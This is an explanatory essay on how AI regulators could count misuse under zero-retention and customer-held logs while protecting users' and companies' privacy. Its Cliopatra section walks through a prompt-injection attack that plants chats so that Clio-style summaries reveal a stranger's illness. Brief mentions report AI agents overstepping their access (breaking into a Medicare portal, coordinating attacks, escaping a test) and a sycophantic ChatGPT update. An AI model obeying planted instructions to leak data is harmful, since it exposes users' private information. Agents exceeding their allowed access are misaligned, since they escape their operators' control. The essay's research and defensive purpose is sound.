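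OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. In September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until that was ready, eligible businesses could use the Fable models with zero retention. These were the generally available half of the affected models. Anthropic's real-time filters still applied to all traffic, according to its *Covered Models*.

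The companies and their customers decided which records would exist. No AI regulator set the 30-day period or ended it, and any regulator that later wants totals will have to calculate them from the records that remain.

### What leaves the customer's cloud

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system designed with more than 100 businesses. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system reached public beta in November. An engineer at a bank might ask Claude to look for weaknesses in the bank's software.

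1. The request goes to Claude, which runs on servers outside the bank, and the answer comes back. The content therefore leaves the bank, as it does with any hosted model.
2. The request and the answer go into cloud storage that the bank controls, encrypted with the bank's own key. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies after this transfer.
3. Automated systems examine a rolling window of the bank's traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen the bank's credentials. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the content.
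4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team retrieves the case and decides what to do.

The third step is the reason for storing anything. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checked each request separately could easily have missed the operation.

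Customers pay their cloud provider for storing, reading and transferring out the data, so in some setups the content probably leaves the bank's storage again when the software checks it. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs the checks and the data stays inside its systems.

None of these steps sends anything to an authority. The bank could choose to forward a Safety Case, much as Bob chose to upload his own keys, but it would be deciding for its employees and clients. A law could also require the bank to report. OpenAI is already legally required to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for staff to review even when a customer has a zero-retention contract.

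Alerting the customer makes sense if a thief is using the bank's account or an agent has gone beyond its instructions. The bank also knows better than Anthropic whether its engineer was running an authorized test. But the bank has to act on the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If the customer is the attacker, the alert warns the attacker. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI learns each alert's category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer.

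With that small signal, OpenAI could also tell a regulator how many severe cyber alerts its business customers generated in a quarter, without anyone reading a conversation. If only the customers have the alerts, the regulator has to ask each of them.

### How much the developer can still count

Developers can still do some counting under zero retention. Software can sort each request into a category as it arrives, add one to a tally and then discard the text. But if a regulator thinks of a new question in July, the developer can't go back to April's conversations to answer it, and an auditor can't read a sample to check the old tallies.

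Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. An auditor could use these to find false alarms but not misuse that the filter missed, because the missed conversations are gone. If this exception extends to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the promise that Anthropic keeps no copies does not cover flagged conversations there.

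A 30-day window is an improvement, but it is still short. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal. If a search of customers' conversations took that long, the earliest records it needed would already have been deleted.

When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud service, the cloud company, not Anthropic, processes the data. Anthropic presumably knows how much use it is paid for, but it would need the cloud company's help to find out how Claude was used.

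The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may see none of its use. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released a similar worm, no AI company's usage figures would include it.

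ENPA counted events on devices that Apple and Google did not own, so local use can in principle be counted. But the two companies controlled the phones' operating systems, and attestation let them reject reports from altered software. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can remove the counter or choose software without one.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | What the developer could count |
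|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention contract | The customer, if anyone; the developer may keep flagged ones | Categories chosen before the requests arrive |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The same, plus alerts about patterns if it keeps a tally of them |
| Cloud company runs the service | The customer or the cloud company | Probably only the volume, unless the cloud company shares more |
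| Open-weight model run locally | The user, if anyone | Downloads at most |

People's reasons for choosing among these arrangements affect the totals. A hospital may run a model locally to protect its patients, and a malware author may do it to avoid being banned, so figures from the developer's own service would understate both medical use and cybercrime.

### What a gap does to a total

Suppose a developer can count only 20 percent of its traffic, and finds 1 violation per 100,000 uses there. In the other 80 percent, there are 10 violations per 100,000. The true rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of traffic:

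(0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 10) = 8.2 per 100,000

The developer reports a rate of 1, which is accurate for the traffic it counted but about one-eighth of the true rate. Neither a bigger sample of the same traffic nor a proof that the developer ran the agreed program would correct this. The bigger sample would only make the reported rate more precise.

Gaps in the count can also create false trends. Suppose a developer has 90 million consumer uses in a year, with 1 violation per 100,000 uses, and 10 million business uses, with 10 per 100,000. The developer counts everything and finds 1,900 violations, or 1.9 per 100,000 uses. The next year, all the business customers move their logs to their own storage and drop out of the count. The reported rate falls to 1 per 100,000, and an official could easily credit the developer's new safeguards with nearly halving misuse, even though nobody's behavior had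 changed.

Real usage studies have gaps that could be this large. Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, the last of whom build Claude into their own software. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. Revenue is only a rough guide to use, but the missing customers clearly account for more than a small share of use. In Anthropic's own figures, API customers also used Claude differently, with automation much more common than on Claude.ai.

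The pilot's coding sample was narrower still, covering only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. A programmer working on an employer's confidential code has a good reason to refuse, so METR's estimates of how much time Claude saves may not apply to such work. Washington State had the same problem with ENPA, because its participants were volunteers.

The direction of the error is hard to guess. Banks have compliance departments, so they may misuse AI less than the public does. But stolen corporate accounts are attractive to criminals, and a company may give its agents access to far more systems than a consumer would.

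A regulator could start by requiring developers to state what share of their traffic each figure covers. They can do this even for zero-retention customers, because they meter requests for billing. In the example, the regulator would then know that the rate of 1 described a fifth of the traffic. If it had grounds to believe the rate elsewhere was between 0 and 10, it could calculate that the overall rate was between 0.2 and 8.2, which is a wide range but less misleading than the single figure.

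To narrow the range, the regulator could choose business customers at random and require each to run the same counting program on its own logs. Customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would already have those logs in their own storage. The requirement matters because customers with something to hide would decline a voluntary survey. A random sample would measure common uses well, but if a handful of customers were responsible for most of the violations, it would probably miss them.

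### Asking the people affected

Another way to learn about uncounted use is to ask the people it affects. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes that people report problems they think an AI system has caused them, and that an administrator combine the reports over time and act when a pattern appears. The administrator could be the developer, a business that uses the system, a nonprofit or a government.

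A single submission, unlike an event report, need not trigger anything. One clinician who complains about an AI note-taking tool may have been unlucky. If many clinicians complain, the hospital may discover that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, and can warn its staff.

The proposal's main working model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two US health agencies run. A report lists the vaccine, what happened afterward and some demographic information. Officials look for problems that appear more often than a baseline would predict, as heart inflammation did with the Covid-19 vaccine, and then investigate whether the vaccine is responsible.

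Informal reports have already helped correct a fault in an AI model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. But according to the proposal, this fault affected nearly everyone and was entertaining to post about. A fault that gives a few hundred people the wrong advice about their pensions might never get attention on social media, which is a reason to have a formal reporting channel.

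Volunteered reports cover people whom usage logs can't, such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's algorithm or a relative worried about someone's attachment to a chatbot. They also don't depend on who stores the conversation, so they could cover open-weight models if the person reporting knows AI was involved.

Like event reports, volunteered reports lack a denominator. Suppose 300 people report that a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline for a benefits appeal. If one in ten affected people reported it, there were 3,000 cases, and if one in a hundred did, there were 30,000. To turn either number into a rate, officials would also need to know how many people asked the chatbot about the deadline. They can look up how many vaccine doses clinics have given, but for chatbots they would need the developer's totals.

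A study of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT had the same limitation. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed this almost immediately, but nobody could tell how common such use was without usage data. Volunteered reports are therefore more useful for helping a regulator decide what to measure than as a substitute for measuring it.

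### Cloud companies as a second source

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the companies that rent out computing power as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. These companies have billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware, which would probably let them tell whether a customer was training a model or running one, and how much computing it used. They could not check more detailed properties without access to the customer's code and data.

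This would help with open-weight models that businesses run in rented data centers. A regulator could learn roughly how much computing goes into such use, and so how much activity the developers' figures leave out. It would still not know whether the models were answering customers' questions or writing phishing emails, and it would learn nothing about use on people's own computers.

The 2024 proposal did not cover services that offer ready-made AI models, where cloud companies now have a bigger role. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's new safeguards on their own platforms, so either could perhaps count the Safety Cases there and report the number per million requests. If the rate on Amazon's platform were five times the rate on Anthropic's own, the regulator would have a reason to ask why, though the cause might be different customers rather than worse behavior.

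Cloud companies have a stake in the industry they would report on. Google hosts Claude but also develops its own frontier models, and Heim and colleagues note that leading developers often run their own data centers or have close partnerships with the companies that do. They argue that reporting rules should also cover computing that a company supplies to itself. The United States began to build a cloud reporting system under a 2023 executive order, since repealed, which would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models.

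Matias and Zhang would go further and have incident reporting cover every company involved in putting a model into use. That would close some of the gaps, but it could count the same event several times. If a language-learning app runs on Claude through Amazon, the app company, Amazon and Anthropic might all report one attempted fraud. A regulator could avoid this by making one company responsible for the count, probably whichever runs the safety checks, and using the others' figures only to verify that count.

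## What do aggregates give away about users and companies?

Adding sources makes a regulator's totals more complete, but every new table gives someone another chance to work out what one person or company contributed. ENPA limited this risk by releasing only noisy counts in fixed bins. Anthropic Insights also releases written descriptions, which can reveal far more than counts.

### Planting conversations to expose someone else's

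*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on Clio, the system now called Anthropic Insights. An outsider who cannot read anyone else's conversations can make the system publish a stranger's medical history by adding conversations of their own. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system.

Suppose the attacker wants to know which illness Bob discussed with a chatbot. They already know his age, his gender and one of his symptoms, perhaps from a mutual friend. The attack takes advantage of Clio's rule against publishing small clusters:

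1. The attacker opens some accounts and plants chats that resemble the one Bob probably had, so that the software is likely to group them with his.
2. They plant one chat fewer than the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50, the 49 planted chats produce nothing by themselves, but with Bob's they produce a published cluster.
3. The planted chats contain hidden instructions to the models that write the summaries, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions make the summary mention the illness in Bob's chat.
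4. The attacker looks through the published summaries for one that matches Bob and reads off the illness.

The minimum size is supposed to protect Bob, but here it confirms to the attacker that his conversation is in the cluster.

The researchers had Claude write 100 medical conversations based on artificial patient records, because attacking real patients' chats would have been unethical. They placed each one among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attack extracted the correct illness from up to 65 percent of the target chats, and when it produced an answer, that answer was nearly always correct.

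The 65 percent figure comes from running Clio on Qwen, a family of open-weight Chinese models that Anthropic had not designed its instructions for. With Claude models, the attack gave an answer for only 17 of the 100 chats, but all 17 answers were right. Someone guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone would have got about four of those 17 right.

The attack also works less often on larger collections, because the planted chats are less likely to land in the target's cluster. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio used Claude models, the success rate fell from 26 percent among 1,000 chats to 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. Even in the largest collection, the attacker could be sure of any answers they got.

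Clio's last safeguard is a model that checks each summary for private information. When Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 summaries from which they had already extracted an illness, it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, often because they contained no names or addresses. But an age, a gender and a few symptoms can together identify a person, even though each is common.

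The method can expose business secrets too. In a test with Claude models, it recovered the access key to a software service from 56 of 100 artificial programming chats. The key was an easier target because the chats told the model to reproduce it exactly.

### An audit that could not have found the problem

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but questioned how practical the attack would be. The company said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to the tool.

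For its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic commissioned an audit from a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish and $1,000 in Claude credits. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

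Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged them impractical. An attacker would not know the researchers' question or the dates of the sample until after the study. The planted chats would also have to be picked in the random sample, end up in the right cluster and get past both automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an adversary. One of the outside researchers, or an acquaintance, could know the study's design in advance and plant chats to suit it. Anthropic had considered a malicious researcher and a malicious user separately, but not the two working together. The auditors also started from finished clusters, so they couldn't plant any chats. Their result is good evidence about that release but little evidence about this attack.

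Peter Kairouz, one of the attack's three authors, works at Google and helped develop two of its competing systems. Anthropic's practical objections are still partly persuasive. If a study samples one conversation in 400, an attacker must plant nearly 20,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and Bob's conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled. A 2 percent success rate would then fall to about 1 in 20,000, before any human review. The researchers reply that criminals already send Claude millions of messages from fake accounts.

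Regular reporting to a regulator would remove some of the obstacles that Anthropic relies on to protect privacy. A law would fix the questions and dates in advance, and a regulator looking for rare events would want the developer to analyze every conversation, so any given user's would always be included. It would be safest for the regulator to keep the written descriptions confidential and publish only counts in fixed categories. Those counts would still need noise, because an attacker could plant enough chats to push a category over any minimum size.

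### What a mathematical guarantee costs

The method for private written summaries that Knop and Liu described in 2025 is called Urania. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, explain how it keeps the model that writes the summaries away from the conversations:

1. The software groups similar conversations using a clustering method that adds noise to the center of each group.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small ones.
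3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts.
4. Another model writes a summary from the most common keywords alone.

A planted chat can still contain instructions, but the model that writes the summary never receives them. Bob's conversation can add at most one to each of five keyword counts, and the noise is meant to hide a change of that size.

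Each of these noisy steps uses up part of the privacy budget, and their epsilons add up. Liu and colleagues tested several budgets on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from an ordinary, unprotected analysis also appeared in Urania's summaries:

| Total epsilon, including 1 for group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list | Topics that survived |
|---|---|
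| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. A regulator would probably stop seeing unusual uses before common ones.

Even the strongest setting gives only a weak formal guarantee. With an epsilon of 5, the definition allows an attacker who accepts 5 percent false alarms to identify more than 99 percent of the real cases. But a weak guarantee can still make attacks less accurate in practice. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania built on Claude models with an epsilon of 25, only 48 percent of their confident answers were right, compared with 100 percent for Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary.

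Google has since used Urania at a much lower epsilon on a much larger population. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images, with a total epsilon of at most 0.04 (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...?*, 2026).

Random sampling helps make such a low number possible, because an attacker can't tell whether Bob's conversation was in the sample at all. If an analysis has a privacy level of ε and includes each conversation with probability q, the level for the whole population is

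ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

For example, an analysis with an epsilon of 4 that includes one conversation in a thousand has an overall epsilon of about 0.05.

The Google team could still describe how people used the tools. For instance, nearly 80 percent of the conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people. But because of the noise, the team could not precisely compare the length or complexity of requests across categories. *SHIP* (2026), a later comparison of such methods, points out that most of them publish each attribute separately. A regulator could learn how many conversations were about medication and how many came from teenagers, but not how many teenagers had asked about medication.

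Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, just as Google's covers single uploads. Extending Urania's guarantee to everything a user writes is still an open research problem.

In Google's sealed-hardware system, the loss of accuracy depends largely on the cap on each upload's contribution. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* explains that a low cap undercounts people who contribute a lot, while a high cap requires more noise for everyone. The software can base the cap on typical contributions, but even that choice can leak information about the uploads.

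Suppose the software ranks 100 uploads by how many categories each falls into, and sets the cap at the 83rd-lowest number. An attacker mixes Alice's upload with 82 that each fall into one category and 17 that each fall into two. The cap will be 1 if Alice's upload falls into one category and 2 if it also falls into a second, embarrassing one, so the cap reveals her secret. Google's software therefore also adds noise when it calculates the cap.

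### Too few companies to hide among

The more one contributor can add to a count, the more noise is needed to hide that contributor. A person usually adds one, but a company can add dozens. Exposure notification ran on millions of phones, while only a handful of companies train frontier models.

If two companies publish a joint total of 19 incidents, the company that had 12 can work out that the other had 7. Secret sharing or sealed hardware would not prevent this, because the company needs only the published total and its own count.

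Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured how much an attacker's uncertainty about one person's salary falls when the attacker sees a group's average salary. The attacker's own salary makes no difference, since they can subtract it. The uncertainty falls less as more people besides the attacker and the target take part. With at least five such participants, the attacker loses less than 5 percent of their uncertainty. Reducing the loss to 1 percent takes 24 such participants.

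If one of five AI developers tried to uncover another's figures, only three others would remain. If those three shared their own figures with the attacker, the target would have no protection.

Baccarini and colleagues found that repeating a calculation with some of the same participants reveals additional information, and that replacing half the participants minimizes this. A regulator couldn't do that with quarterly reports from frontier developers, because mostly the same companies would report each time.

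Noise can't solve the problem either. Imagine that five developers had 12, 7, 3, 2 and 1 incidents, a total of 25. The regulator wants to publish the total with an epsilon of 1 that protects each company, and it caps each company's count at 20. It has to choose the cap without looking at the data, so it leaves some room above what it expects. Laplace noise that can hide a change of 20 has a standard deviation of

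√2 × 20 / 1 ≈ 28

That is more than the total of 25. The published number would be below zero about one time in seven, and 95 percent of the time it would be between −35 and 85.

A cap of 5 would reduce the standard deviation to about 7 but would also cut the two largest counts to 5 and the total to 16. Keeping the cap at 20 and reducing the noise to a tenth of the total would require an epsilon of about 11, which guarantees almost no privacy. With 500 companies averaging five incidents each, the original noise would be only about 1 percent of the total.

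The regulator can still protect users with a little noise, because each person adds at most one to a count. A developer with 12 users who broke a rule might then appear to have 11 or 13, which would reveal almost as much about the company as the exact count.

### Keeping secrets from rivals and from the regulator

Some usage figures contain trade secrets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how a developer divides its computing power between internal and public models. A competitor could use this split to learn about the developer's research strategy, or about a new model long before its release. News that one company had moved a lot of computing power to internal research could also push others to do the same.

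These are reasons to keep the figures from rivals, but not from a regulator that doesn't build AI models. Developers may also want to hide figures because they are embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues accept that limiting publication cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices concerning. Part of a regulator's job is to find such practices, so embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold figures from it.

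The simplest solution is to have each developer file its own figures confidentially. If the regulator knew that one company had 12 incidents and another had 1, it could decide which to inspect, which it could not do from a joint total, however accurate.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed a similar division. Details of how companies build and deploy models would go only to the government. Reports of harms and safety measures would also go to other developers that contribute their own. A report could describe how someone had misused a model without revealing the model's design or training data. The government would see the company's name, but it might be removed from the version other developers receive.

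There are so few developers that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. A report that a coding agent had escaped from a certain kind of test could identify the company to anyone who knew which developers ran that test. The proposal acknowledges this difficulty. It also points out that some safety information is commercially sensitive, since a technique for making a model safer can be part of what makes it commercially valuable.

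Confidential filing requires companies to trust the state to keep their secrets. Hackers might steal the filings, and officials might leak them or take jobs with competitors. A rival could also request them under a public-records law. California and New York have exempted incident reports from such requests, but a new duty to file usage figures would need its own exemption.

A blanket exemption would also prevent journalists and researchers from checking whether the regulator had acted on what it knew. If the exemption for each company's figures expired after, say, two years, it would protect most business plans and still let the public judge the regulator later. Details that could help an attacker would need longer protection.

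### Publishing later, or less precisely

Delaying publication works well for secrets that lose their value over time. A sudden increase in computing power might reveal a training run in March, but competitors will know about it anyway once the resulting model comes out in September. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give such information to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay. The regulator could still act on it immediately.

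They also suggest publishing high-level or normalized figures. For example, a developer could set its first quarter's computing use at 100 and report the next quarter as 140, which shows growth of 40 percent without revealing the actual amounts. But anyone who learned the true amount for one quarter could calculate it for all the others.

The regulator could report incident counts in bands. With bands of 0, 1 to 4, 5 to 19, and 20 or more, it would report that two of the five companies had 5 to 19 incidents and three had 1 to 4. Readers could work out that the total was between 13 and 50, which is a wide range but more useful than a noisy total that might be negative.

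Bands offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The company with 12 incidents would learn that exactly one rival had between 5 and 19, and might identify that rival through industry gossip. Bands can also distort trends. A rise from 4 incidents to 5 would move a company up a band, while a rise from 5 to 19 would not show. The regulator would have the exact counts, so these distortions would affect only the public.

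### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Companies that don't trust the regulator with their figures could compute a total together. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed this for banks after the financial crisis. Even institutions as important as AIG and Lehman Brothers had not been required to report figures such as their borrowing and exposure to other firms. Banks protect their methods mainly through secrecy rather than patents, so they had reason to resist disclosure.

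In the proposed method, every bank sends every other bank a random number. Each bank takes its secret figure, adds the random numbers it received, subtracts those it sent and publishes the result. In the paper's example, three banks have figures between 0 and 1:

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret figure | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random numbers received | 1.1 and 0.3 | 1.4 and 2.9 | 2.1 and 2.3 |
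| Random numbers sent | 1.4 and 2.1 | 1.1 and 2.3 | 0.3 and 2.9 |
| Published number | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The banks add or subtract 3 as needed to keep every result between 0 and 3. The published numbers add up to 3.6, and subtracting 3 gives 0.6, the correct total. The random numbers cancel because one bank added each of them and another subtracted it.

Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the method on real-estate loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, using figures that were already public. The method needs at least three banks and assumes that they follow the rules and don't collude. It can't verify the secret figures, so Abbe and colleagues say regulators would still need random inspections and severe penalties.

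The paper also argues that banks would have little reason to lie, since nobody would see their individual figures. This argument is less convincing for AI incidents, because a high total could lead to stricter rules for the whole industry, so every developer would have a reason to underreport them. A false figure would also be harder to trace, because a regulator that doubted the total would have to inspect all five companies.

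Employers in Boston have used joint computation for real. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure differences in pay between men and women, but at first no outside organization would accept the legal risk of holding the raw salary data. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe the system that Boston University built instead:

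1. Each employer enters its payroll totals, by gender and type of job, in an ordinary web browser.
2. The browser adds a random number to each total and sends the result to the university.
3. It encrypts the random numbers so that only the council can read them.
4. The university adds up the disguised totals, and the council adds up the random numbers. The council subtracts one sum from the other to get the true total.

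Neither organization can see an employer's payroll unless the two collude. The system required at least five employers, but its designers did not calculate how much the totals might still reveal. Baccarini and colleagues later did so in a study of salaries.

In 2017, 114 employers contributed data on 166,705 employees, about 16 percent of the Greater Boston workforce. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that the results showed a wider pay gap than official estimates. For every dollar that white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The Boston Women's Workforce Council now repeats the measurement every two years, according to its *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*.

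The council wanted to understand the city's labor market and had no plans to penalize anyone, so nobody needed to know which employer paid women least. An AI regulator, however, may have to investigate a particular company, and joint computation would hide the individual company's data it needs. Confidential filing is the better choice for frontier developers for this reason.

When companies report to different governments, regulators could each collect confidential filings and then jointly compute a worldwide total without exchanging any company's figures. At least three regulators would have to take part, because with only two, each could subtract its own subtotal from the total and learn the other's.

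It would also suit business customers that store their own AI logs, because they far outnumber developers. If a regulator chose 300 hospitals and banks at random, and they averaged 10 safety alerts each, the total would be 3,000. Even with a cap of 20 alerts per customer and an epsilon of 1, the noise would be only about 1 percent of that total.

The regulator would have to plan for typing errors. Lapets and colleagues found that when nobody can see individual entries, mistakes are difficult and often impossible to correct. A hospital that typed 3,000 instead of 30 would roughly double the total, and nobody could tell which hospital had made the mistake. The Boston software warned people about suspicious entries before they submitted them. The regulator could also use a range proof like ENPA's to reject any entry above the cap, though this would miss mistakes that don't exceed it.
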